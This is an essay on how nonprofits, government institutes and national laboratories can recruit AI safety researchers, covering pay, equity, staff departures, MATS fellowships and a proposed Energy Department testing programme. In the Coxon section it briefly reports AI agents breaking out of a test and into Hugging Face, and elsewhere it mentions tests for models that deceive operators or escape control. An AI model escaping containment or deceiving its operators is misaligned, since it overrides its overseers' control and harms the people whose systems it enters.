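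Redwood's tax returns give rare evidence of which staff stayed. It had 38 employees in 2022, according to Intellispect, and its return for that year names five members of technical staff. Only one still appears in the 2024 return. The best paid earned about $385,000 in 2022 and left in June 2023, so a high salary was not enough to keep that person. In total, the 2023 and 2024 returns show that five technical staff left.

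The returns don't show why the five left or who employed them next. Some may have gone to AI companies, and their later papers could be used to trace them. The spending figures can't settle the matter. Redwood's total pay bill fell by about 85% between 2022 and 2024, but in 2022 it also employed a head of operations for Constellation, a Berkeley AI safety centre, and moving such work elsewhere would have reduced the bill even if no researchers had quit.

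At least one move was to another nonprofit. A member of Redwood's technical staff in 2022 appears under the same name in METR's return for 2024. Their total pay was about $296,000 at Redwood in 2022 and $268,000 at METR in 2024, so they seem to have changed employers without a raise. The field has few senior people, which also shows in its boards; FAR.AI's chief executive was an unpaid director of METR in 2024.

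### Whether to pay near company rates

A salary close to the companies' base pay makes the job possible for people who would otherwise need savings or a rich partner. But a researcher who takes $450,000 over a full company offer still gives up a lot of money, so someone who cares mainly about pay will choose the company. A nonprofit can therefore offer a comfortable salary and keep some of the screening for commitment that low pay is supposed to provide. The Mexican experiment is consistent with this, since higher pay attracted abler applicants with no obvious loss of public spirit, although the sums were far smaller.

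High pay also makes more sense when researchers use expensive equipment. If each one needs $500,000 of computing a year, hiring a weaker researcher to save $100,000 reduces the cost of the work by perhaps a tenth, and could easily reduce its value by more. Good pay can bring in people from outside AI safety too. A philosopher at Resolution's lowest level earns at least 50% more than the AI safety researcher on UC Berkeley's scale. If that persuades good philosophers to work on alignment, the field gains researchers whom no company or government institute was employing.

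The strongest objection to raising pay is that much of the money goes to people who would have come anyway. Suppose a nonprofit with 40 researchers on $200,000 doubles everyone's salary and attracts ten more people. Its annual pay bill rises from $8 million to $20 million, so each additional researcher costs $1.2 million a year. If eight of the ten came from AISI and other nonprofits, public-interest research has gained only two people, at $6 million each. This leaves out any improvement in the quality of applicants or in how long people stay, both of which could be large, and the eight may do better work with more computing and better colleagues. But a donor who funds several of these organisations should care a lot about where the recruits come from.

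A bidding war is worse for employers that can't freely raise pay. Resolution and METR can respond to each other's offers within weeks, whereas AISI would need permission to raise its ceiling and a university must follow its published scale. Donors could therefore unintentionally weaken the public institutes. Resolution has set aside a small part of its grant for outside research and wants formal ties with other organisations, which may reduce the harm. Grants can fund a project at a university or a smaller nonprofit, but they don't replace a supervisor who has left.

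Raising pay only for the hardest posts to fill would be cheaper. If the nonprofit in the example kept 35 researchers on $200,000 and paid five research leads $450,000, its pay bill would rise by $1.25 million instead of $12 million. METR already leaves room for something similar by offering to exceed its salary range for exceptional people. But it is hard to decide who counts as exceptional, especially when a current research lead learns what the new one earns.

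## Where safety researchers go when they leave an AI company

Public-interest employers are short of experienced researchers, and the frontier AI companies employ many of the people they need. Some safety researchers leave these companies, often after a disagreement. But those who leave can also join another AI company, start a nonprofit or give up AI research.

### Eight known departures

Nobody seems to publish a full list of the safety researchers who leave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The table lists a convenience sample of eight people who worked on safety at one of these companies and whose next step is at least partly public. Each left, or started the next job, between January 2024 and November 2026. The sample omits several other well-known departures and everyone who left quietly, so its proportions can't be applied to safety researchers in general.

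| Researcher | Company they left | When | What they did next | Kind of destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | AISI from April 2024, then Resolution | Government, then nonprofit |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | 2024 | AI Futures Project | Nonprofit |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | 2024 | Anthropic | Another company |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI | 2024 | Co-founded Guidelight AI Standards | Standards organisation |
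| Nicholas Carlini | Google DeepMind | 2025 | Anthropic | Another company |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic | 2026 | Stayed in or around the AI industry | Probably another company |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | 2026 | Planned to study poetry | None |
| Collin Burns | Anthropic | 2026 | CAISI, for a few days | Government |

Irving and Burns, the two who went into government, were both hired for senior posts, and neither is still there. Nobody in the table left for an ordinary technical job in government or for a university, partly because such moves are less likely to make the news. AISI mentions former employees of all three companies in its job adverts, so some people have evidently joined it without attracting attention. The table also omits unpublicised moves between companies, and there may be many more of those.

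### Leaving one company for another

Leike co-led OpenAI's research on aligning superintelligent systems until he resigned in May 2024. He complained publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic the same month. Carlini, who studies how attackers can fool machine learning systems, also went to Anthropic, at first for a year. Carlini (2025) explains in *Career Update* that Google Brain was by far the best place for open research when he joined in 2018, but that a lot had changed since then, including its merger into DeepMind.

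Both men had reasons to leave their employers, but neither chose a public employer. Anthropic's seven founders also left OpenAI to start another frontier AI company. They left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, according to former employees quoted in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

The earlier inequality helps separate a researcher's reasons for leaving a company from their reasons for taking a public job. A researcher with the $770,000 company package might fall out with management so badly that staying feels like losing $500,000 a year. The job is then worth $270,000 to them. A public job that pays $195,000, with a mission they value at $300,000, is worth $495,000, so they should prefer it to staying. But a second company that offers the same package without the quarrel is worth $770,000. The quarrel makes the researcher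 willing to leave, but the public job still isn't their best option. The second company can also grant new shares to replace the ones they forfeit, which a government can't do.

A public employer has a much better chance of hiring a researcher who objects to all the AI companies, because no rival company can solve the problem by offering the same work under different managers. But the public job still has to compete with nonprofits, campaigning and time off. Sharma left the field altogether, according to PC Gamer. Adler's new organisation sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, and he told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed". People who think this won't go to Anthropic, but they may not want a government job either.

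### Kokotajlo and the right to criticise

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as its systems became more powerful. OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused, although by his own account the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

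When the terms became public that May, OpenAI said it would not take away former employees' vested equity, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo kept his shares, but he had refused to make the promise before he knew he would keep them. His case is therefore unusually good evidence that a researcher will risk a great deal of money on principle. However, the principle was the freedom to criticise a company, and he used that freedom to start a nonprofit that publishes forecasts about AI. We can infer little from his case about whether he would have accepted a government salary, or government rules about what he could say.

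### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The table omits Jacob Coxon because he wasn't a safety researcher. A 27-year-old British mathematics graduate, he spent three years at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he moved to Anthropic in May 2026 because he thought it was more open about safety.

Coxon grew more worried over the summer, particularly after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He took his concerns to his managers and considered a safety job at Anthropic, but decided that even working there "felt like being complicit in the race". Before leaving he met Kokotajlo, who reportedly told him that quitting was the right decision.

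Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September in a series of posts in which he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that it would cut corners later under pressure to keep up.

He left Anthropic after four months with no shares, because employees have to stay for six before any vest. The size of his award isn't public. If it was $1.6 million over four years, like the award in the earlier example, he would have received the first $200,000 by staying two more months, until November, when Anthropic went public. If the company had fixed the number of shares at its April tender price, that first instalment would have been worth about $640,000 at the IPO price, and he would have had three and a half years of vesting left.

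Coxon still owned OpenAI shares, so acting on his principles didn't mean giving up his only savings. At Stanford University on 9 November, he called the shares "blood money" and admitted he liked having it. After people mocked him online, he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He hadn't yet named any recipients.

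Coxon went into campaigning rather than a new research job. He was due to testify at a New York City Council hearing on AI in October, and on the day of Anthropic's IPO he spoke to protesters outside its headquarters. He told the news agency AFP that he planned to work for a nonprofit. The English version of AFP's story suggests this might be in AI safety research, whereas the French version, Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), suggests foresight research. Foresight is close to Kokotajlo's work and fits better with Coxon's next remark, that he would ideally do safety research but didn't think there was enough time.

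He now considers AI risk a political problem and believes only political action will slow the companies down. This limits what a public research employer could offer him. AISI could have hired him without sponsoring a visa, but published accounts of his plans don't mention the institute, and we don't know whether anyone there approached him. Someone willing to give up a large sum to leave a company may still have no interest in testing its models for the government.

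### Worried employees who stay

Coxon urged researchers at the AI companies, including Anthropic, to think about what the next few years would feel like. Fortune (2026) read this as a call to follow his lead, but it isn't clear how many did. More than 1,100 AI company employees had signed the 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* when it launched, which suggests that many worried people express their concern without resigning.

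Signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, especially when a thousand colleagues have signed too. The signatories may include people who wanted only modest changes, or who work in sales or law and couldn't do a public employer's research. Still, 2% of them would be 22 people, or about a fifth of AISI's technical staff, so even a small number of technical people from this group would matter to a public employer.

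Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has been especially open about his worries while keeping his job. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger replied to Coxon's posts in agreement and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. A high estimate of the danger can be a reason for someone like him to stay, if he thinks he can reduce it most at the company, so recruiters who assume that frightened researchers are ready to leave will often be wrong.

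### The argument for working inside a company

A researcher inside a company can study its newest model before anyone outside knows it exists, and can use far more computing power than most public employers can afford. They can also influence the product directly. If they find a training method that makes a model deceive users half as often, the company could use it in the next release. An outsider would have to publish the method and hope the company tried it.

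Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to start a "race to the top on safety" by showing that careful development can also succeed commercially. If that is right, a safety researcher who helps Anthropic succeed also puts pressure on its competitors. Coxon would reply that the same work helps Anthropic keep racing. Both claims are hard to test because nobody can observe how other companies would have behaved without Anthropic.

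Irving used to accept much of the case for doing safety research at companies, because of their scale and close access to frontier models. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls this "a bad take". He still thinks some work is easiest inside a company, such as experiments that need full-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or complete access to a leading model's internals, but he writes that he was wrong to treat this work as the most important part of the field. He attributes the narrow range of safety strategies that companies pursue to shared culture and some groupthink, as well as to the companies' real advantages.

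Irving's opinion deserves weight because he has worked at OpenAI, at DeepMind and in government. But he published it when he was about to start an independent organisation, so he had an interest in believing it.

Resolution, the organisation he started, stays outside the companies for the freedom to raise the alarm and for a wider range of approaches. Its founders concede that joining a company would have solved their problems with model access and security, and let them see how the models are trained. They also think that some alignment problems are best tackled from inside.

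Hubinger's comments show that Anthropic's staff can say alarming things in public and keep their jobs, so the first reason may be weaker than it looks. But a company can more easily tolerate a general warning about the next decade than a detailed paper, released a week before a launch, arguing that its new product is unsafe. An independent researcher has no manager who can delay that paper. This is a stronger argument for joining a nonprofit than for joining a government, since CAISI's staff currently can't publish their model tests at all.

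The second reason is harder for a company to address, because even if managers promise a new recruit time for unusual theoretical work, there will always be a model to release and an urgent safety problem to fix first. Resolution's founders expect to feel the same pull towards urgent work. They plan to resist it by making a varied set of projects part of the organisation's culture from the start, and by working with other independent groups.

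The better place to work depends on the research question. Someone who studies how very large training runs change a model's behaviour probably needs to be inside a company. Researchers who compare models from several developers, or work on the mathematics of overseeing systems more capable than people, can do most of that work elsewhere. A public employer will have more success recruiting these researchers, and would be unwise to promise those who study large training runs the access they would have at a company.

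### Whether share sales free people to leave

Employees who have sold shares can more easily accept a low salary, but a rising share price also increases what they lose by resigning before the rest have vested. Weinberg writes in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that an employee who received options on $1 million of Anthropic stock in 2024 would have about $66 million on average once it all vests. If this employee started in mid-2024 and the options vest evenly over four years, about $39 million had vested by the IPO. They could live comfortably on any government salary, but leaving that day would have cost them the other $27 million.

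Anthropic had 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 in September 2026, so at least 82% of its staff that September had joined after 2024. If their first equity awards vest evenly over four years, more than half of each award was still unvested at the IPO. Those who joined by late 2022 would have finished vesting their first awards and would forfeit the least by leaving, unless they have received large new ones. But there are few of them, and their employers have had years to promote them into jobs they may not want to give up.

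The little evidence available suggests that shares have so far kept people from leaving. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* cites Andrew Benson, head of Hill.com, which tracks private-company shares, as saying that Anthropic had lost very few staff and that employees understood what leaving could cost them. Benson gave no departure rate, and his firm can't tell why people stay; they may simply like the work. Anthropic's managers do seem to worry about the influence of money, however. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reports that the company has asked job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero.

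In an earlier case, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, according to 虎嗅网's *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. That is an average of nearly $11 million each, enough to make salary a minor concern for many of them. Some of the sellers could have moved to public employers in the year since, but nobody seems to have published a count. Because former employees could sell too, at least some people had been able to leave before getting their money.

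The same is partly true at Anthropic, where former employees can also sell in the first selling period, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Some people may still stay until they know how much money they will have. Wealth advisers describe Anthropic employees who are confident in the company but want cash soon in case the share price falls. More large blocks of shares will be released after the annual results in early 2027, and again by about mid-May. If many employees have been waiting for cash before they resign, departures should rise in those months. OpenAI's planned listing in 2027 could delay similar decisions there.

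Wealthy employees can also support public-interest work without leaving. Anthropic matches the shares that its staff pledge to charity, and about half of them take part. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports that those hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged. An early employee with $10 million in vested shares could pledge $5 million and, with the match, direct $20 million to charity. That would pay for about 45 researchers for a year at a safety nonprofit where each costs about $440,000 a year. Few people could contribute as much by changing jobs. But nonprofits already have trouble finding experienced researchers to hire, and an employee who donates and stays does not ease that shortage.

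## What researchers choose at the start of their careers

Experienced researchers at AI companies often have shares they would lose by leaving. People starting out have none, and they gain more from good supervision, so public employers should find them easier to afford. The data broadly support this for beginners without a company offer. We know much less about beginners who could choose between a company job and a government one, because surveys record the first jobs people took and the jobs they said they wanted, but rarely the offers they refused.

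### Where MATS fellows went

The best-documented way into the field is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a nonprofit programme in which newcomers do research under experienced mentors. A fellowship now lasts ten weeks and pays $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and $8,000 a month for computing. Many fellows aren't fresh graduates; their median age in summer 2024 was 27, according to *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, a page of forum posts by the head of MATS.

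The fullest report on what MATS alumni did next is a 2024 survey. Its 72 respondents made up 46% of those who took part in the first four programmes, up to summer 2023. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person was working on making AI more capable.

The 49% includes people on company safety teams, and the survey gives no separate shares for companies, nonprofits, government, universities or further study. MATS said it was tracing each person's employer separately, but it doesn't appear to have published the result.

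About 85 alumni didn't reply, so the share still doing alignment work could have been anywhere from 36%, if all of them had left the field, to 90%, if none had.

The survey also can't show how many of the 21 or so independent researchers chose to work independently. Some may have turned down jobs to pursue their own ideas, while others couldn't get one. One person had spent years applying for any AI safety position that fitted their constraints, and found short-term grants too stressful. Just over half of all respondents had got past the first round of interviews for a job. Among those who gave details, 64% accepted an offer, for a total of at most 25 jobs.

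MATS has become more selective, and its later cohorts may care about different things. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by one of the people who run the program. A critic there claims that half of recent participants couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. The essayist disagrees, but accepts that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on strategy, and approves of the change. Neither offers much data. If the critic is even partly right, newer fellows are more like ordinary machine learning graduates, and a public employer's mission would do less to persuade them.

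An analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey splits the results by cohort, but its employer figures aren't believable. By its count, about 81% of 106 people worked at a frontier AI company and 95% at an AI safety organisation. It also counts all 18 members of the newest group as working at a frontier company, although their programme had begun only that summer. The categories must overlap, so we can't tell whether later cohorts favour companies more.

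### What new doctorates want and where they go

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed people with AI doctorates several years ago, before company pay reached its present level. Of those surveyed, 75% would consider a future job in academia, 68% one at a large company and 31% one in government. Between 64% and 70% called growth opportunities, professional culture, technical challenges and ownership of their research extremely important. Respondents rated government below both academia and the private sector on all four.

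Kidd gives a newer figure for AI safety, writing that 87% of MATS alumni are interested in working at a government AI safety institute and that several already work at AISI. He takes this as a sign that MATS finds technical people who are happy to work for government wages. But alumni can express interest without committing to a job, and the same person may be just as interested in Anthropic. The small number at AISI doesn't prove that alumni are reluctant to work there either, because we don't know how many applied or got offers.

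The first jobs people actually take look very different. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* asks university computing departments in the United States and Canada about their students, including those who finished doctorates in 2024–25. The table covers the 2,093 doctoral graduates of US universities.

| First destination | Graduates | Share of all graduates |
|---|---|---|
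| Industry | 935 | 44.7% |
| Academia | 488 | 23.3% |
| Government | 44 | 2.1% |
| Self-employed or other | 37 | 1.8% |
| Unemployed | 11 | 0.5% |
| Unknown | 578 | 27.6% |

Among new computing PhDs whose employment is known, 61.7% went into industry and 2.9% into government, according to the Computing Research Association. These figures cover all of computing, although AI and machine learning make up the largest speciality, and "industry" includes far more than frontier AI companies. Some departments don't take part in the survey, and the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) gives an average response rate of 73% for US institutions.

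Among departments that reported every year, industry's share fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share grew when industry's shrank, and government's stayed small throughout.

Although 31% would consider government, only 2.9% went there, perhaps because most of the 31% prefer something else when they have to choose, or because government offers very few suitable jobs. The two surveys also cover different people in different years. Departments recorded only 44 new doctoral graduates in computing entering government, so a programme that hired 20 a year would increase that number by almost half.

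### Why beginners may accept less

Beginners have no shares to forfeit, and many have only modestly paid alternatives. A MATS stipend works out at $60,000 a year plus housing. Even AISI's lowest research salary, about $87,000, would probably feel like a raise to someone on that stipend, a typical doctoral stipend or a small grant. Accepting the job is therefore no evidence that they would turn down company pay.

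Beginners seem to value learning highly. In the 2024 survey, 72% of MATS alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. MATS reported that lack of mentorship was one of the obstacles to an alignment career that shrank most for participants in the next programme. An employer with good supervisors can therefore offer beginners something that an experienced researcher might not need.

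Publishing also matters more at this stage, because a beginner has little else to show an employer. Of the alumni who answered in 2024, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, though often only as a forum post. A public institute that lets junior staff publish under their own names has an advantage over one that keeps its results secret, as CAISI now does.

About 30% of alumni would have joined MATS without any stipend, but this is limited evidence that they put mission over money, because the sums were small. The stipend was $4,800 a month in summer 2023, so working unpaid for two or three months would have cost them roughly $10,000 to $14,000. The graduate in the earlier example who takes a $120,000 public job over a $450,000 company package gives up $660,000 in two years, around fifty times as much.

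MATS also uses low pay to select people. It cut its stipend from $50 an hour to $40 to support more fellows, then to $30 after 85% of surveyed alumni said they would accept that. Kidd argues that a programme should pay less than technology internships because accepting less money shows commitment to the cause. This may work for a ten-week programme that applicants also expect to help their careers. Over several years, low pay would favour people with family money or no better offer.

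Public employers probably also find it easier to recruit researchers early in their careers because fewer of them have children to support. A single 27-year-old can share a flat in London on £90,000 and save some of it, while a parent supporting two children there on the same salary might struggle. Nobody seems to have measured how much this affects recruitment in AI safety.

### What pulls beginners towards companies

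Student debt pushes new researchers toward industry. American computing departments usually fund their doctoral students, so debt is more likely to affect people who stop at a bachelor's or master's degree. About 80% of the MATS alumni surveyed in 2024 had no doctorate. Someone with $100,000 of debt might clear it within a year on a company salary but could need five years on a public one.

Immigration rules can prevent graduates from taking a job, whatever it pays. Students who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents earned 50.4% of computer science doctorates in the Taulbee data, and departments didn't know the status of another 21%. An American employer that can hire only citizens therefore can't consider at least half of these graduates. AISI has an advantage here because it can sponsor visas for technical staff. The total supply of graduates may also shrink, since new doctoral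 enrolments in computer science fell by 15% in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association.

A well-known company name also helps with later job applications. In the 2025 survey, 30 alumni credited MATS with strengthening their résumé, nearly as many as the 32 who credited it with improving their skills. People who value having a short fellowship on their résumé will probably value having Anthropic or OpenAI on it even more. One alumnus surveyed in 2024 planned to pause a PhD to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic. They wanted to do useful alignment work, but also to build career capital and savings.

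AI companies start competing for safety researchers before those researchers have permanent jobs. Anthropic's safety fellowship pays more than three times the MATS stipend, though MATS also provides housing. Some of the mentors MATS alumni valued most came from the leading AI companies, so those companies may already know the best fellows well by the end of the programme. A public employer with researchers to spare could gain the same advantage by lending them as mentors.

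A beginner with a full company offer, like the graduate who would give up $660,000, has much more to lose than the average MATS alumnus, so being young doesn't by itself make a researcher cheap to recruit.

### From a first job to a career

MATS has published some evidence that people stay in the field. In a recruitment notice for its ninth programme, it claimed that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, including more than 200 at employers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, AISI and METR. MATS was recruiting, so it had an obvious reason to present good results. The 80% would also include someone who left AISI for Anthropic, since both jobs are in AI safety.

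There seem to be no published data on how long junior recruits stay with a public employer or where they go next. Individual careers show only what is possible. MATS's profile *Alan Cooney* describes a start-up founder who joined the programme in autumn 2022 and went on to lead AISI's Autonomous Systems team. But another company acquired his start-up in 2023, so he may have had savings that most beginners lack.

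Moves in the other direction are just as easy to find. Three early alumni told MATS they were working on AI capabilities. Two of them were in pretraining at Anthropic, and one of those two was also doing alignment work. Another alumnus, who worked on AI policy in the US government, said they were focused mainly on building experience. A public employer shouldn't plan on keeping someone like that for ten years, but it can benefit from their work for two or three.

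### The cheapest recruits and what they lack

Judging by the data, the cheapest people to attract are outside the companies: independent researchers on short grants, doctoral students who want to work on safety, and capable applicants whom training programmes turn away. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. About 600 reached the final stage and about 120 got offers, so roughly 480 came close. Kidd says that many rejected applicants are very proficient researchers or engineers who can't find better options. He wrote this when MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, so the pool of good rejected candidates may be larger now. But some of them will have company offers, and nobody has published how many.

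Hiring beginners saves an employer much less money once it counts the time needed to train them. Kidd describes training researchers as slow, with a high drop-out rate, and often dependent on apprenticeship under scarce mentors. MATS uses about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. A new team with ten juniors and one senior researcher would have a far worse ratio, even allowing for mentors who give MATS only a few hours a week. If each junior needed half a day of individual supervision every week, the senior researcher would have no time left for research.

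Junior researchers also need someone to decide what is worth studying. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the skills they wanted. Research taste, the ability to pick a promising question and scope it sensibly without constant guidance, is especially hard to teach. Without it, a junior team might run a hundred careful tests of a model and miss the most important one. *AI safety undervalues founders* predicts that AI will take over or assist with more of the running of experiments, which would make research taste more valuable and junior labour less so.

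An employer that saves money on juniors should therefore spend some of it on people who can lead them. Ten juniors on $120,000 and one senior researcher on $450,000 would cost an average of $150,000 in salary, compared with about $127,000 if the senior earned $195,000. That modest increase would make hiring a good leader much more likely, but a public pay ceiling may forbid it, and nonprofits such as Resolution are looking for the same experienced people.

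## What a US national laboratory safety programme could attract

A national laboratory may be able to pay a senior researcher more than AISI or CAISI can. Contractors run 16 of the 17 laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy*, so most staff work for a university, a nonprofit or a company. They aren't civil servants, so the federal pay scale doesn't cover them. The University of California, for example, runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory day to day under a contract with the Department of Energy, which sets the laboratory's objectives.

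The department claims that contractors can attract leading scientists who "likely would not work for a Government laboratory", and mentions the laboratories' 62 Nobel laureates. This is weak evidence about AI researchers, because the department is defending its own system and the laureates' careers mostly predate a job market in which young researchers can earn millions of dollars in shares.

### Laboratory pay and who approves it

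The Department of Energy repays the contractor for salaries only if it considers them reasonable. Its August 2026 order, *Contractor Human Resource Management Programs*, requires the official in charge of each contract to approve the overall design of the pay system and any incentive plan. The department also approves the individual pay of the laboratory's top official and of key people named in the contract. A laboratory can therefore probably offer an ordinary researcher $300,000 without separate approval from the department, if its approved pay system allows it. The order applies to a laboratory only once its contract includes it, so some laboratories may still be working under older terms.

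The federal government can still limit pay at the national laboratories. In December 2010 the Department of Energy froze contractors' pay rises to support the administration's plan to save money. Researchers who join a laboratory to avoid civil service pay could still face the same kind of freeze as civil servants.

Adverts for nuclear jobs give a rough idea of what the laboratories pay. Energy Job Search's *Radiological Assistance Program (RAP) Nuclear Scientist/Engineer*, apparently for a post at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, listed a salary range of $168,780 to $214,032 in September 2025. A job-board copy of Lawrence Livermore's *Deputy Nuclear Facility Engineering Operations Lead* (2026) gives a single salary of $309,555. Neither job is in machine learning, and laboratories in cheaper parts of the country may pay less.

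Still, $309,555 is almost 60% more than AISI's ceiling of about $195,000, so a laboratory can evidently pay some senior people well. The top of the nuclear scientist's range is about 10% above AISI's ceiling, and even the bottom is above the $156,000 that UC Berkeley pays its best-paid AI safety researchers on the published scale. The researcher in the earlier example, with a $770,000 company package, would give up about $460,000 a year at the higher salary and $556,000 at the top of the nuclear scientist's range. Laboratory pay would therefore help more in competing with other public employers than with the AI companies.

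### Proposals for a programme

The most detailed proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme for testing advanced AI systems, which the bill defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The programme would run standardised and classified tests, including attacks by experts as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies. It would look for signs that a system could deceive its operators, escape their control or help an adversary build weapons.

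Developers would have to take part and, if the department asked, provide a model's code, training data or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A company that refused couldn't legally release the model and would be fined at least $1 million a day. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, argues that this duty amounts to regulation, even though the bill doesn't give the department formal power to regulate AI companies.

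Unlike AISI, the programme could therefore promise candidates access to unreleased models. Its researchers could compare the weights and training data of several competing developers, which nobody inside a single company can do. That might be worth a large pay cut to someone who wants to know why models deceive people. But the bill provides for reports only to the developers and to Congress, and much of the testing would be classified. A researcher who wants to publish might find the job as frustrating as one at CAISI.

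The bill doesn't set pay or staff numbers, or require the department to use a national laboratory. It also provides no new money, so the department would have to fund the programme by taking money from other work. Sixty staff on an average of $200,000 would cost $12 million a year in salaries alone, more than CAISI's whole budget. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

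Congress has shown little urgency. In June 2026, nine months after the bill was referred to the Senate commerce committee, LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, still listed that referral as the latest action. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. An earlier, much larger proposal has lapsed. It would have given the department $2.4 billion a year for five years to build AI systems, evaluate their risks and train staff, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024).

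A laboratory could start something smaller without a new law. Google DeepMind announced a programme on biological misuse in July 2026, and The AZB's *Google DeepMind Launches AI Bioresilience Program* lists Livermore and AISI among its partners. Google DeepMind has also advertised a job, *Senior Standards and Governance Manager, DeepMind*, overseeing classified and unclassified government tests of its models. A laboratory team of ten or fifteen people could grow out of voluntary work like this, but it would depend on the companies' goodwill, as AISI does.

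### What the laboratories have, and what AISI has

The laboratories' most distinctive asset is classified knowledge of nuclear weapons. If a model gives a user twenty pages of advice on designing one, an outside tester can check the physics against public textbooks but may not be able to tell whether the advice would work, whereas a weapons designer with access to classified data could. Very few employers can offer that kind of work, and a frontier AI company can't get the data simply by hiring a designer.

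Several laboratories also operate some of the largest publicly owned computers in the world. These machines would appeal more to an academic than to someone from OpenAI. A safety team would have to compete with many other scientific projects for time on them. They should be large enough for many experiments on openly available models, but a candidate should ask how many hours the programme has secured.

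Laboratory jobs can last a long time. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Design Physicist* (2026) is an indefinite career post, and so is the engineering lead's job. AISI, by contrast, hired many of its best-paid staff for two years. The Department of Energy's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* describes the laboratories' work as long-term. If Congress ended an AI programme after seven years, a good researcher might move to another project at the same laboratory. Working for a contractor may also protect researchers from the kind of political removal that ended Collin Burns's time at CAISI, though the department could still cancel the programme.

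AISI is well ahead in other ways. Its staff can brief ministers directly, while a laboratory researcher's findings would normally pass through laboratory managers and the Energy Department before they reached the White House. AISI has already tested unreleased models from several companies. In December 2025, the British government and Google DeepMind agreed to do joint research on making AI decisions safer and easier to interpret, according to Fortune. AISI's recruits can also expect to find experienced colleagues, while the first person to join a laboratory programme would have to trust that such colleagues would join later.

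### New researchers

Someone who has just finished a doctorate or a training programme would probably come for a good first research job, and some laboratories let researchers publish. Idaho National Laboratory, for instance, advertised for a data scientist to apply large language models to nuclear engineering and publish the results in scientific journals.

Citizenship is the biggest obstacle. Work on nuclear weapons information requires a Q clearance, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Nuclear Systems Reliability Engineer* (2026) states that this clearance requires US citizenship and a federal background investigation. That would exclude at least half of new computer science PhD graduates. An unclassified project could avoid the problem. For example, a graduate on a visa could study whether an openly available model lies to its users, but couldn't compare its answers with secret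 weapons data.

Drug testing is a smaller obstacle. Livermore tests external recruits to these cleared jobs for drugs, including marijuana, which may surprise candidates from the San Francisco area because marijuana is legal in California. A candidate who learns this only after several interviews might drop out, and a recruiter who doesn't know the reason could blame the salary.

The evidence for this group is moderate at best, because MATS alumni expressed interest in government AI safety institutes, not nuclear laboratories. A new programme would also have few people to supervise beginners in machine learning.

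### Engineers with unvested equity

An engineer a few years into a company career might want independence from the company or access to its competitors' models, but unvested equity makes moving to a laboratory very expensive. The researcher in the earlier example, who has $2.4 million in unvested shares, would lose $1.9 million to $2.7 million by spending two years at a laboratory on a salary of $214,000. Lost salary accounts for only $312,000 of that total.

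Job adverts can understate the pay gap. In October 2026 Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that engineers on his team earned $550,000 to $1.1 million in total and told applicants to ignore the lower figure in the advert, according to NDTV Profit's *'No Degree Required'* (2026). His team builds tests for AI coding systems, and safety staff may earn less, but a laboratory programme would need similar skills. Even at the bottom of his range, an engineer who moved to a $214,000 laboratory job would lose $336,000 a year.

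Other employers also want to hire engineers who are ready to leave. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a job market that resembles a professional sports draft.

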